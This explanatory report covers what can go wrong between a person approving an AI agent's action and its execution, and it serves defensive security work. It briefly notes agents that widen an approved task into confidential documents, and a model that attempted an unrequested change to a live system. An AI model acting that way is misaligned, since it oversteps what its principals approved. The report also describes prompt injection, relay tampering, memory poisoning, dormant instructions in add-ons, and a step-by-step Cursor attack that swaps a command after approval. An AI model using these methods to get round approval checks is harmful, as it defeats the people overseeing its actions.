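# When an AI model or another component can no longer be trusted after an action has been approved

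## What happens between approving an AI agent's action and carrying it out?

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model operate other software as well as write text. It works in a loop. The agent calls the model, tells it which tools it may use, executes the tool calls that come back, and feeds the results into the next round (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *The Proxy Knows Too Much*). A tool call is a short structured instruction, normally written by the model, that names a tool and its arguments. Some tools only look things up, but others send emails, delete files or move money, and an organisation will usually want a permission step for those.

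Approving an action and carrying it out happen at different times, and often in different programs. *Authorization*, or approval, is a decision, made by a person or under a policy, that a particular action may go ahead. The *effect* is the change the action makes outside the AI system, such as a payment or a deleted file. The *path* is every component the action passes through between approval and effect.

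### A $50 refund

A customer of an online shop writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for $50 back. The shop's support agent finds the order and proposes a refund. The proposal is within company policy, which allows refunds up to $500. An employee reviews each refund and approves this one. A payment service then returns $50 to the customer's card.

To the employee this looks like one event, a click and a refund. A typical deployment has seven components handling it.

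| Component | Receives | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runtime (the program that runs the model in a loop) | The customer's message, then the model's tool call | Conversation and tool list to the model; the tool call to the shop's systems |
| Model API relay (in some deployments) | All traffic between runtime and model | The same traffic, unchanged if it works properly |
| Model | The conversation and the list of tools | A tool call: refund, this order, $50 |
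| Policy engine | The tool call and the caller's identity | Allow or deny |
| Approval screen | The pending tool call | The employee's yes or no |
| Tool server | The approved tool call | A payment request in the payment service's own format |
| Executor | The payment request | The same request with the shop's credentials attached |

**The runtime** handles the refund more often than anything else in the table. It assembles the text that the model reads, keeps the history, holds the pending refund while the employee decides, and then sends the call onward. It can alter the refund at any of those points. According to *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), a design for controlling agents from outside the runtime, a fully hostile runtime might fabricate requests, change recipients, replay old authorizations, or mix up sessions.

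Many agents reach the model's provider through a **relay**, an intermediary that offers several providers behind one address and handles the billing. The relay ends the runtime's encrypted connection and opens a second one to the provider. In between, it holds everything as readable text, including prompts, tool results, tool calls and any passwords. Xie and colleagues point out that the agent cannot tell whether it got the provider's exact answer or a substitute. According to Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) in *Your Agent Is Mine*, this is because no provider enforces cryptographic integrity between the client and the model. So if a relay changes $50 to $450, the runtime has no signature to check the number against.

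**The model** only produces text, but that text specifies the tool, the order number and the amount. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a request usually becomes an internal goal, then a plan, then tool calls, and finally a concrete operation that has all its parameters and may differ materially from the request.

An attacker can change the call in two places. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants text in something the model reads, such as the customer's message, so that the model itself writes a different call. A malicious relay instead replaces the model's harmless call on the way back, so the attack works even if the model behaves perfectly. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) draws this distinction for coding agents.

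**The policy engine** is software that decides by fixed rules whether a requested action is allowed. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells one for agents. It works with a gateway, a trusted component that agent requests must pass through. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the service intercepts all agent traffic through the gateway and evaluates each request before the agent can reach a tool. The sample rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* permits use of the refund tool when the user is "John" and the amount is under 500. If no rule matches, the engine denies the request, and a matching "forbid" rule overrides any number of "permit" rules.

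The rule's inputs are the caller, the tool, the gateway, the tool's arguments and some tags from the caller's login token. They don't include whether the lamp was broken, and the rule permits a $450 refund as readily as a $50 one. The engine also enforces the rule as coded, even where the code differs from the written requirement. In a harmless slip, AWS's tutorial gives the requirement as "$500 or less" but its code tests for *less than* 500, so the engine would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

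**The approval screen** shows the pending call in a form a person can read. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. In its specification, *Tools* (2026) recommends that a human should always be able to deny a tool call, and that the application should show the call's inputs to the user before sending it. The protocol does not require any particular kind of user interaction. The employee approves what the screen displays, and a faulty screen can leave out a field or show an outdated one.

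**The tool server** receives the approved call and translates it for the service that will act on it. Tool servers are now numerous. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. The translation can go wrong by accident. For example, if the payment service counts in cents, a server that multiplies by 100 twice will turn an approved $50 payment into a $5,000 one.

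The tool server also has little context of its own. The July 2026 version of the protocol removed sessions, so each request is now independent and includes the client's identity and the protocol version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that is supposed to check the employee's approval has to find it in the request or look it up elsewhere.

**The executor** holds the credentials and carries out the action. In Ma and Schmid's design, it is a separate component and the only one that can call outside services. Simpler products don't separate it, so the executor is whichever program has the payment key, often the tool server or the runtime itself. Any program with the key can order any payment the key allows, even one the model never proposed. The payment service pays when it receives a valid key and a well-formed order.

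### Where approval ends and the effect begins

The employee's click completes the authorization, but no money has moved yet. The payment begins when the payment service accepts the order, and the shop can still hold the order back until then.

Researchers use different terms for the point at which an approved action takes effect. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, calls the last point where the system can withhold an effect the *commit boundary*, and the component that makes the effect durable the *sink*. Wu and colleagues use *execution boundary* for much the same point. Das (2026) uses *effectuation* for the first step that makes an action capable of producing its consequence, in *Execution Finality for Agentic AI*, an individual author's draft and not an adopted internet standard. Effectuation comes just after the boundary that the other two terms describe,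 though the difference is small for most purposes.

The shop might pay the refund a few milliseconds after the employee approves it. If the employee approves it on Friday evening and the shop sends its refunds in a batch on Monday, the delay might last a weekend. In the meantime, the customer's bank may have reversed the original charge, or a manager may have withdrawn the approval.

The order of events determines which components act between approval and execution. In the version above, the model writes the tool call and the employee then approves that call, so the model and the relay have finished their work before the approval. Many agents work in the opposite order. Santos-Grueiro describes an agent that reads an approval, prepares the request, and commits it later. An employee who types "fine, refund her" into a chat has approved an intention, and the model then writes the actual call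 and sends it through the relay, so both components act between the approval and the refund.

### The older ideas behind this

Most of these concepts date from computer security work in the 1970s and 80s, when people worried about many users sharing one machine.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, introduced the **reference monitor**, a component that stands between programs and the things they try to use and allows or refuses every access. It can be relied on only if it meets three conditions, which Wu and colleagues list as complete mediation (programs cannot go around it), tamper resistance (nobody can modify it unnoticed) and verifiability (it is simple enough for people to check that it works). The shop's gateway and policy engine together are an attempt at a reference monitor for refunds.

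*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles, including **complete mediation** and **least privilege**. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. If someone has left a spare payment key in the runtime for testing, payments can bypass the policy engine, and mediation is incomplete however good the rules are. Least privilege requires every program and user to work with the smallest set of rights the job needs. A support agent's key should be able to refund existing orders but not pay a new bank account.

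Surapani and colleagues propose applying complete mediation to agents by checking each tool call at the moment of use, instead of relying on a broad credential that the agent got at the start. They also distinguish two terms that people often confuse, *authentication*, which establishes who is making a request, and *authorization*, which determines whether that request is allowed. Authenticating the payment request can confirm that it came from the support agent, but not that anyone approved it.

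**The confused deputy** is a story that Hardy published in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988 and called "nearly true". A company that rented out computer time had a compiler (a program that translates code) in a system directory. The compiler kept usage statistics there, so it had permission to write to any file in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One day a user named the company's billing file, which the user didn't have permission to write to. The compiler did, so it overwrote the billing data with the debugging output.

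The compiler had authority from both the user and the company but no way to tie each write to the right one, so it went wrong without anyone breaking in. An agent that issues refunds has the same problem. Customers cannot issue refunds but the agent can, so a customer whose message steers the agent towards someone else's order is using the shop's authority.

**The time-of-check to time-of-use gap** is the interval between checking a condition and acting on it, during which the condition can change. *Operating System Integrity in OS/VS2* (McPhee, 1974) described it for an IBM operating system. In Santos-Grueiro's example, an agent prepares to deploy a piece of software, and then the owner revokes the only approval. The software, its destination and its specification have not changed. Right before deploying, the service confirms that the version is current, but it doesn't check whether the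 deployment is still permitted.

**The trusted computing base** is everything that has to work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. The US Department of Defense made the term standard with its 1980s evaluation criteria. "Trusted" is slightly misleading, because it means that a component's failure would break the guarantee, not that the component is reliable. In a simple deployment, the guarantee that the shop pays only what an employee approved depends on the approval screen, the runtime, the tool server and the executor. Santos-Grueiro's design has a much smaller base. It leaves out the agent, the prompts and the tool responses, and keeps the sink, the component that checks approvals just before the sink, the policy, and the services that issue approvals and other facts.

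**Bearer tokens**, such as ordinary payment keys, are credentials that work for whoever holds them. Das notes that anyone who copies, steals, forwards or replays one can use it outside the setting it was meant for. A *bound* credential carries conditions that the executor has to check before acting. For example, it might cover one refund of $50 on one order and work only once.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification gives an everyday example of the difference between identifying something and having permission to use it. A server may give the model an identifier for a shopping basket, which the model repeats in later calls. If callers log in, the specification advises servers to treat the identifier only as a name and check the caller's rights on every call. If they don't, the identifier is unavoidably a bearer token, which lets anyone who has it use the basket, so the specification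 advises servers to make it hard to guess and limit its lifetime.

### The threat model

A threat model states which failures a design has to withstand. In the one considered here, a person or policy soundly approves an action, but before the action takes effect, a component involved in carrying it out stops being trustworthy, because an attacker has taken control of it or because it has become faulty.

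Das targets nearly the same case, an approval that is valid at one time and a path that someone later abuses or compromises. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) observe in *SoK*, their survey of agent security, that security designers often treated authorization as a stand-in for trust, expecting a program to behave once a system had let it in. That assumption fails here. The employee was right to approve $50 for the broken lamp, and every record of that decision is genuine, but the payment service still receives an order for $450, or for a different card.

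## Why should the components in between not be trusted?

The shop can set up its executor to pay any order that arrives marked as approved, or to compare the order with what the employee approved and pay only if the two match. In the first setup, every component on the path has to work properly for the right customer to get the right amount.

According to Das, existing systems commonly use the first setup. A policy engine or approval service finds that a request looks permitted, and the next component may accept that finding and complete the operation. The approval is genuine, but it covers only the request as the employee saw it. An attacker can change the payment without tampering with the approval by taking over any one component that handles the request afterwards. Because the attacker can choose which component to take over, the payment is only as safe as the weakest one.

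Das has patents pending on a remedy, and so has an interest in the problem looking serious. But the reasoning is the old principle of complete mediation, which doesn't depend on that remedy. In their review of 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues do not treat even the main agent, which plans the task and hands out the work, as inherently trustworthy. The system has to judge each action the agent proposes by who delegated it, under what policy, and where the information behind it came from.

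### How much the check is worth

Some invented figures give a feel for the size of the effect. Suppose a refund passes from an approver through five intermediaries to an executor. Each of the seven has a 1% chance per year of being compromised, independently of the others. If the executor pays anything marked as approved, the refund is safe only while all seven are sound. The chance that at least one fails during the year is

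1 − 0.99⁷ ≈ 6.8%.

If the executor checks the approval itself, a compromised intermediary can delay or block the refund but can't alter it unnoticed. Only the approver and the executor matter, and the chance falls to

1 − 0.99² ≈ 2.0%.

The difference grows if one intermediary is worse than the others. If a relay is at 10% and the other six components stay at 1%, the first figure rises to about 15.3%, while the second remains 2.0%.

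Components assumed to be independent often share a cloud account, an administrator or a software library, and one stolen password may open several of them at once. In the extreme case, a single event with a 1% yearly chance compromises all seven. The yearly chance of failure is then 1% with or without the check, because the executor is compromised too. The check helps only if the executor is properly separate from the components whose work it checks.

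Failures can also coincide across many deployments. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, imagines an organisation that runs the same agent with the same add-on on laptops, build servers and cloud accounts. If the add-on contains a dormant malicious instruction, one message can activate it in every deployment. An average failure rate of 1% per deployment per year could then mean that every deployment fails in one year out of 100 and none fails in the other 99.

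The 2.0% also leaves out what the check itself requires. The executor needs a genuine copy of the approval, a way to learn if it has been withdrawn, and a record of which approvals it has already used. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026), a design that follows an approval through to the outcome of the action, lists many trusted parts, including the screen where the user reviews the request, the signing service, the registries of users and roles, the software that puts requests into a fixed form, the database of current approvals, a trusted clock, and the component that holds the credentials.

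If the check adds three trusted parts to the approver and executor, and each part again has a 1% chance of failing in a year, the yearly chance of failure is about 4.9%. With five added parts, it is back at 6.8% and the shop gains nothing. The added parts therefore have to be fewer than the intermediaries they replace, or less likely to fail.

There is a decent reason to expect the components in between to be sounder than a language model, because comparing two records is a job for a small program that people can read and test. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a specification for controlling agents' actions as they happen, explains that a language model can produce different outputs from the same input, that nobody can reliably inspect its reasoning, and that its output depends on a mixture of weights, prompts, retrieved text and tool results. An agent may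 pass its tests and then behave differently when it meets something new.

### Four ways to misuse a good approval

A compromised or faulty intermediary can misuse the approval of a $50 refund in four ways:

- *Substitution*: the $50 goes to another account.
- *Widening*: the refund goes to the right customer but exceeds what the employee approved. $50 becomes $480, which still passes the shop's policy because the limit is $500.
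- *Replay*: the shop pays the $50 twice on one approval.
- *Staleness*: a manager withdraws the approval on Saturday, and the shop pays on Monday anyway.

*Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026), a second draft specification, gives the example of a refund of 50 that becomes 5,000. An ordinary policy engine with a $500 limit would stop the larger refund. A $480 refund is harder to catch because the only thing wrong with it is that nobody approved it.

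Substitution can happen even when nothing has changed since the approval. In an example from Santos-Grueiro, the approval covers ticket 42 but the request targets ticket 99. The approval is still in force and neither ticket has changed, so a check for recent changes does not detect the substitution.

An executor that only compares the payment order with the approval will catch substitution and widening but miss replay and staleness, because the second $50 order is identical to the first and an order can match an approval that has been withdrawn. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) therefore lists more to recheck immediately before the action takes effect: its content and scope, the current policy, whether anyone has revoked the authority, and whether the system has already used the approval.

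### What each component can do

The table below applies the four failures to the refund. The rows for injected context, the model and the relay assume that the model writes the tool call after the approval, as when an employee types "fine, refund her" into a chat. If the employee approves a finished call, these three failures can still occur when the agent retries or rewrites it.

| Component | How it can turn | What it can do after the approval | Failures |
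|---|---|---|---|
| Injected context | Someone plants instructions in a message, document or memory entry | Lead the model to name another account, raise the amount or request the refund again | Substitution, widening, replay |
| Tampered weights or serving | Someone alters the model, or the server answers from a different one | Produce a different call, perhaps only when a certain phrase appears | Substitution, widening, replay |
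| Agent runtime | An intruder takes it over, or an update breaks it | Change any field, send the call twice, or hold it until the approval has lapsed | All four |
| Stored session | Someone edits the saved conversation, or an administrator restores an old copy | Change a paused refund, or bring back a used or withdrawn approval | All four |
| Sub-agent (an agent that does part of the job for another) | It receives manipulated instructions or has a broader key than it needs | Treat approval of one refund as permission for others | Substitution, widening, replay |
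| Relay | Its operator or an intruder rewrites the traffic | Replace the model's call on its way back, or deliver an old one again | Substitution, widening, replay |
| Changed tool definition | The tool's owner alters it after the shop's review | Send the same request to another server, or add shipping costs by default | Substitution, widening |
| Poisoned software dependency | A library in the tool server has a malicious release | Use the server's rights to alter, repeat or delay the order | All four |
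| Approval screen | A malicious script or a bug affects the page | Attach the click to another pending refund, submit it twice, or fail to pass on a withdrawal | Substitution, widening, replay, staleness |

Injected context can persist beyond the conversation in which it arrived. In one of Errico's examples, an attacker plants a false preference in an agent's long-term memory, so that the agent copies a certain address on every email with financial data. The agent keeps doing this in later sessions without further action by the attacker. A shop's agent might similarly store a false preference that a customer wants refunds on a different card.

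Matsuoka lists many people who could plant something of this kind, including the model's developer, anyone who fine-tunes or compresses the model afterwards, the maintainer of a plugin, and anyone who can write to the agent's memory. The resulting tool calls can look the same in every case. An investigator would need different evidence for each, but an executor can compare the order with the approval without establishing who was responsible.

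Researchers have built the individual parts of such attacks in experiments, often with high success rates. Matsuoka found no public record up to 5 August 2026 of the full scenario, in which a dormant instruction spreads through many agents, is activated by a trigger and causes coordinated damage. The rows for the model and its memory are therefore based on sound demonstrations of the parts, but not on a known case of the full scenario.

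The company that runs the model can also change or misuse the service without altering the weights. In *Secure and Privacy-Preserving AI Interoperability under Article 6(7)*, a draft about voice assistants, Das (2026) points out that the program on a phone may work as intended while a compromised cloud server sends it malicious instructions. The phone's owner gave permission to an assistant, much of which runs outside the phone.

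When an agent pauses for approval, the program has to save the pending action, so the stored session matters. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, examined how agent frameworks handle these pauses. In four of the eight cases they could measure, a plug-in function, a stored history or whoever resumed the run could change what ran after the approval.

Sub-agents are a problem because each handover loses information. Errico describes a manipulated agent that passes on instructions that look legitimate to the next agent, which cannot see that anything went wrong earlier. Surapani and colleagues add that sub-agents may have their own hidden prompts, memories and credentials. The employee who approved one refund may not know that a second agent exists.

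Tool definitions can change without a break-in. A shop might approve a server because its tools only look up orders, and a month later the server's owner might add a tool that cancels them. Das calls this "verb creep" and argues that new functions, wider arguments and replacement servers should not inherit the earlier approval. *Tool-Dispatch Finality* (2026), another draft specification, warns that a call may show no sign that a hostile tool or a sub-agent caused it. If the last component runs every call the model picks, any policy applied earlier is only advisory.

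A dependency can do damage even if the approved text arrives unchanged. *Agent Approval Laundering* (2026) studies coding agents and assumes that the link between the agent and the approval step is sound. A person approves one command, and the developer tools then expand it into further effects. For example, a configuration file may select the server behind a tool's name, so someone who edits that file changes what the approved name refers to. Unlike in the rest of the table, protecting the command in transit would not help here, and the approval would have to cover the command's further effects.

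### The same failures without an attacker

Replay happens easily by accident. The payment service sends the $50, but the connection drops before its confirmation arrives. The runtime treats the payment as failed and tries again, so the customer gets $100. Tong and colleagues describe a worse version, in which the system marks the first attempt as failed and issues a replacement approval. The first payment was only slow, so both go through, each with its own approval.

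Widening can happen by mistake. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) include non-malicious model errors and careless configuration in their threat model, alongside attackers. In one of their examples, a user asks for an entry of 23.50, and a request for 2350 must fail the check. A model that dropped the decimal point would produce that request.

The agent can also go beyond its approved task without any attack. In Errico's example, a user asks for help preparing for a client meeting. The agent looks up the client, reads some emails, notices a mention of competitors' prices, searches for those, and ends up in confidential strategy documents. Each step has a plausible reason, but together they widen the task beyond the meeting preparation the user approved.

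A new model version can cause trouble even when nothing else changes. Das reports an unnamed case in which a more capable model led an agent to attempt a change to a live system that the previous version had not attempted, with the same tools, permissions and prompts. Nelson (2026), in *Agent Delegation Receipts*, proposes tying a user's authorization to a cryptographic measurement of the model. The action would then be blocked if the model had been maliciously swapped, and an ordinary update by the provider would require a new authorization. This is strict, since providers update models often, but it reflects the fact that the user gave permission to an agent running on a particular model.

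An approval can become out of date even when every component is working as designed. Santos-Grueiro counts ordinary simultaneous activity as part of the threat, such as a user revoking the approval or another program changing the record while the agent prepares its request. The shop can then make a payment that nobody currently approves.

### What five published designs trust

Five designs from 2026 specify in some detail what is trusted and what isn't. In all five, the model's output carries no authority, but the designs differ on which other parts are trusted.

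| Design | Untrusted | Trusted | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errico | Model, agent framework, user inputs, tool outputs, documents, memory | The control system, its keys and policies, operating system, network, hardware; tools and human approvers only in part | Tampering with weights or training data, deception of approvers, bugs inside tools, security of stored memory |
| Ma and Schmid | The whole agent runtime | Gateway, store of protected data, policy engine, executor | Rules that are too coarse, a compromised gateway or executor |
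| Santos-Grueiro | Agent, prompts, web pages, tool responses, data from sub-agents | The service that makes the change, the approval checker, its policy, the issuers of approvals and other facts | Dishonest issuers, facts missing from the policy, routes around the check, information already disclosed |
| Tong and colleagues | Planner, agent and sub-agents, including stolen or repeated messages | Review screen and signer, request processing, approval database and clock, component with the credentials, host computer | Compromised hosts, undeclared routes, quality of the policy, guessing what the user meant |
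| Kodathala and colleagues | Model, context, tools, runtime, the computer they run on, and every channel the agent can write to | A gateway on a separate computer, the user's phone and its passkey | A person who knowingly approves harm, leaks through permitted reads, routes around the gateway, a compromised phone |

The papers disagree most sharply about whether the computer itself can be trusted. Errico trusts the operating system and hardware, and Tong and colleagues assume a host under the maintainer's control. Kodathala and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the agent's computer, so a password or passkey stored there gives no protection. If an agent runs on a laptop, a confirmation window on the same laptop could be adequate under the first two assumptions, but it fails under the third.

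They also differ on how far to trust the person who approves an action. Errico trusts human approvers only partly, because someone could deceive or pressure them. Kodathala and colleagues assume an honest person who may not be paying attention. Tong and colleagues start from a list of actions that the user has already approved on a trustworthy screen, and don't consider whether the user decided well.

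Errico can exclude tampered weights from the specification's scope and still treat the model as untrusted. The specification offers no way to find or prevent the tampering, but it would still apply its rules to any request from a tampered model, just as it would to a request from a model that had processed a malicious email.

All five papers treat the component that applies the rules and the one that makes the change as trusted. Each paper also proposes its own design and treats the parts of that design as trusted. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that any particular last step deserves trust, though it is good evidence that the architecture needs a trusted last step, since nobody has found a way to do without one.

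The designs also assume that every route to the effect passes through the check, which is easy to get wrong in practice. Tong and colleagues require the people who maintain a deployment to keep a list of all credentials, programs and network connections that could bring about a protected action. Their prototype checks the deployment against that list, but it cannot discover a route that someone forgot to include, such as the spare payment key in the runtime.

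### What the threat model leaves out

The threat model considered here begins with a sound approval and assumes an honest executor.

It therefore doesn't cover an unwise approval. If the lamp arrived in perfect condition and the employee approves the refund anyway, the executor will correctly pay $50 that the shop didn't owe. Checking the approval more often wouldn't prevent this, because the employee did approve that payment.

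The threat model also excludes cases where the approver is deceived or dishonest. The customer might impersonate a manager on the phone, or the employee might be refunding a friend. An approval screen that shows $50 for a $480 request is excluded too, because the approver is deceived before clicking. The threat model does cover a screen that shows the request correctly but then attaches the click to a different request.

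The third exclusion is a wrong policy. Ma and Schmid acknowledge that their design can allow an action on the wrong object if the rules are too coarse to distinguish it from the right one. The information a rule relies on can also be wrong. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a language for writing agent permissions, warns that a compromised directory can return the wrong address while the monitor correctly follows its lookup rule. Suppose the employee approves a refund "to the card on file" and a thief has changed the card on file. The thief gets the money even though the order, the approval and the rule all agree.

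The last exclusion is a compromised executor. The executor holds the payment key, so no check that runs before or inside it will stop it once it is compromised. The shop can reduce the damage by asking the payment service for a key with a low daily limit.

The threat model concerns effects, so it leaves out two further harms, disclosure and obstruction. Ma and Schmid treat disclosure as a separate problem, since a hostile runtime that has already read a customer's bank details can pass them along even if the executor refuses every payment. A compromised relay can always obstruct a refund by dropping it, leaving the customer waiting for money that the shop has approved. Most of these designs make obstruction somewhat more likely, because they refuse to act when they can't confirm the approval.

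### When a single early check is enough

Checking again at the executor is less valuable when actions can be undone cheaply and easily. With the invented figures above, the check lowers the yearly chance of a compromise by 4.8 percentage points, from 6.8% to 2.0%, so it is worth paying for only if a compromise would cost more than about 21 times what the check costs per year. Payments will often meet that condition. An agent that labels support tickets probably won't, if an employee can correct a wrong label in a few seconds.

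The weakest-component argument also depends on there being several components. If one process shows a request, waits for a yes and carries it out at once, there is no relay to rewrite the request and no delay in which the approval can lapse. Kodathala and colleagues found that this can work in AutoGen, a framework for building agents. Its approval step for running code asks each time and then runs exactly the code that the person approved, and it passed their tests for exact matching and single use. A similar step in another framework, CrewAI, also asks every time, but a plug-in function that runs later could still change the arguments. An attacker who controls the process can bypass either step, but could also bypass a later check in the same process.

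In tests by Tong and colleagues, the strictest form of checking, which allows only actions that exactly match the approved list, reduced agents' success on legitimate tasks by 35.4 to 43.8 percentage points. That loss is too large to accept when the checks protect only something minor, such as ticket labels.

As a compromise, Das suggests a quick check against locally stored rules for frequent, low-risk actions within limits set earlier, and a full check for large payments or changed destinations. Even the quick version keeps a final check at the executor. But dropping that final check seems reasonable when the action only adds a label that someone can remove with a click.

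It is hard to tell which actions are reversible. Errico has a separate category for effects that trigger others in connected systems. If the shop's Monday batch pays every ticket labelled "refund approved", then adding that label has the same effect as ordering a payment, and the labelling agent needs the same check as the agent that sends refunds.

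## Do approvals in current agent products cover what is executed?

Approvals in current agent products do not always cover what is executed. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories (vendors' public notices of security flaws) in which someone had approved one thing and the product could do another. Thirteen concern OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs commands on its owner's computers. Two concern Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and two concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

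Santos-Grueiro set the inclusion rules before reading the advisories. The vendor's text, or the matching record in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities, had to mention a version with a fix, an approval or standing permission, and a lasting effect that went beyond that approval or permission. The rules exclude forged approvals, actions that ran without any approval, and errors in how a product parses a command.

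Some similar flaws therefore don't count. GitLab's *OpenClaw's POSIX node system.run safe-bin allowlist could be widened by shell expansion* (2026) reports that OpenClaw could check a command before the shell expanded it into something different, but that is a parsing error. Rashidi's *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes two Claude Code flaws, both since fixed, that let a malicious project run code or extract data before the user had decided whether to trust it, so there was no approval yet to exceed.

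Santos-Grueiro also excluded four ambiguous advisories. A language model that independently applied the same rules agreed on 18 of the 21 inclusion decisions, so the exact total is slightly uncertain.

In five of the 17 cases (the first five rows below), a file, setting or policy changed after the approval and the product went ahead anyway. In the other 12, the product did something the approval had never covered, so no later change was needed.

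| Product | What someone approved | What could run | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A tool server's entry in a settings file | The entry's command after an edit | 1.3 |
| OpenClaw | A command that runs a script | The script after a rewrite | 2026.3.8 |
| OpenClaw | A command | A different program, after a change to the folders searched for it | 2026.3.1 |
| OpenClaw | A command in one folder | The command in another folder, after a link changed | 2026.2.25 |
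| OpenClaw | An action waiting in a queue | The action, after the policy became stricter | 2026.3.22 |
| Cursor | The command in a dialog | The command with arguments the dialog hid | 1.3 |
| OpenClaw | A command on the allowed list | A different command line | 2026.2.14 |
| OpenClaw | The command on display | A different program | 2026.2.25 |
| OpenClaw | One exact command | The same program with other arguments | 2026.8.1 |
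| OpenClaw | A command inside a wrapper program | A different inner command | 2026.2.22 |
| OpenClaw | A command in one folder | The command in another folder | 2026.8.1 |
| OpenClaw | A file transfer on one computer | The transfer on another computer | 2026.8.1 |
| OpenClaw | A run on one computer | The run on another computer | 2026.2.23 |
| OpenClaw | The command on display | The command with arguments the display left out | 2026.2.24 |
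| OpenClaw | A request | The request with different environment settings | 2026.2.26 |
| Claude Code | A plugin at one fixed version | The latest code on a branch with the same name | 2.1.179 |
| Claude Code | A trusted folder | Automatic commands from another folder | 2.1.84 |

Many of the 12 products record an approval more broadly than the action that was approved, like a shop that files the employee's approval of one $50 refund under "refunds approved". This does no harm while every component works properly, but a component that later turns hostile can choose any details the record leaves out.

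### Arguments missing from the dialog

Cursor can install a tool server from a web link. The user clicks the link, reads a dialog showing the command Cursor is about to run, and accepts. According to MITRE's *Cursor's MCP Install Deeplink Does Not Show Arguments in its User-Dialog* (2025), the dialog left out the command's arguments.

The arguments are everything after the program's name, and they often matter more than the name. A command shell, for example, runs whatever instruction its arguments contain. A user who read the dialog carefully but saw only a familiar program's name could still have started any command.

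Cursor 1.3 added the arguments to the approval dialog, though the security firm Adversa AI later reported that a long command could still extend out of view. This is a case of a misleading approval screen, which strictly falls outside the threat model.

### A script rewritten after approval

When an OpenClaw user approved the command "sh ./script.sh", which runs a script file, OpenClaw checked that the command had not changed before running it, but did not check whether the file had. According to GitHub's *OpenClaw's system.run approvals did not bind mutable script operands* (2026), whoever requested the approval could rewrite the script afterwards and run the new version under the old approval. An agent that can edit files could do this without outside help.

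OpenClaw's developers fixed this by having it take a snapshot of the script at approval and refuse to run the script if the file had changed since. This took several attempts. Their fix of 7 March 2026 covered shell scripts and a few other kinds. The next day they found that it missed scripts run by Bun and Deno, two programs that execute JavaScript, and they added those on 9 March.

The flaw then appeared again with two more script runners. According to OSV, a database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, OpenClaw took snapshots only for commands that used a runner on a fixed list, and it skipped the final check for all others. Version 2026.3.11 changed the default so that OpenClaw refuses the command when it can't make the check.

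Code added to protect approvals can itself cause an agent to execute something the user did not approve. GitLab's *OpenClaw's Node system.run approval hardening wrapper semantic drift* (2026) describes such a case. In OpenClaw version 2026.3.1, the protective code rewrote some commands after the user had seen them, so a user could approve a command that only printed a word and OpenClaw could run a local script instead.

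### A link that points somewhere else

A symbolic link is a file system entry that points to another file or folder. Anyone with the right permissions can change its target without changing its name.

OpenClaw divides the work between a gateway, which matches commands to approvals, and "nodes", the computers that run the commands. The gateway compared the working folder's path as text, while the node followed any link in that path only when it started the command. GitHub's *OpenClaw's system.run approval TOCTOU via mutable symlink cwd target on node host* (2026) describes the resulting time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Someone could redirect the link between the two steps, and the command would run in a folder that nobody had approved. A command meant to delete old files could then delete the wrong ones.

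Version 2026.2.25 refused working folders that were links. A further GitHub advisory, *OpenClaw* (2026), explains that it still allowed links higher up in the path. If the approved folder was an ordinary folder inside a linked one, redirecting the outer link had the same effect as redirecting a linked working folder.

Since version 2026.2.26, OpenClaw has recorded the command, folder, agent and session in a fixed plan at approval time, and it uses the plan's values when it runs the command. It also rejects paths in which someone could redirect a parent link.

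### A tool-server entry edited after approval

A Cursor project can include a settings file that lists tool servers for the Model Context Protocol. Each entry has a name, a command that starts the server, and the command's arguments. Teams often keep this file in a shared code repository, so one person's edit reaches the whole team.

Cursor asked each user to approve an entry once. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that it then remembered the approval by the entry's name alone. The researchers, who work at the security company Check Point, demonstrated an attack in four steps:

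1. The attacker adds an entry with a harmless command, such as one that prints some text.
2. A colleague opens the project, sees the prompt, and approves.
3. The attacker keeps the name but replaces the command with one that gives remote control of the computer.
4. The colleague's copy of Cursor picks up the edit and runs the new command without asking.

Cursor also ran the command again every time the colleague opened the project, so a single approval gave the attacker lasting access. The attacker needed either permission to edit the shared repository or a way to write files on the victim's machine, according to MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), which gives the vendor's description. The record rates the flaw's severity at 7.2 out of 10.

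Check Point reported the problem on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any edit to an entry, even an added space, now triggers a new prompt. Because the check compares the entry's text, it would presumably still miss a change inside a script that the entry starts. OpenClaw had to solve that problem separately.

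### One fix, one condition

Santos-Grueiro found that almost every fix in the table checks a single fact, usually at execution, such as whether the script matches its snapshot or whether the computer is the one specified in the approval. In seven cases the fix makes the product record more or show the approver more.

Some fixes also check slightly too early. OpenClaw now checks the policy when the gateway delivers the queued action to a node, but the policy could change again before the node runs it.

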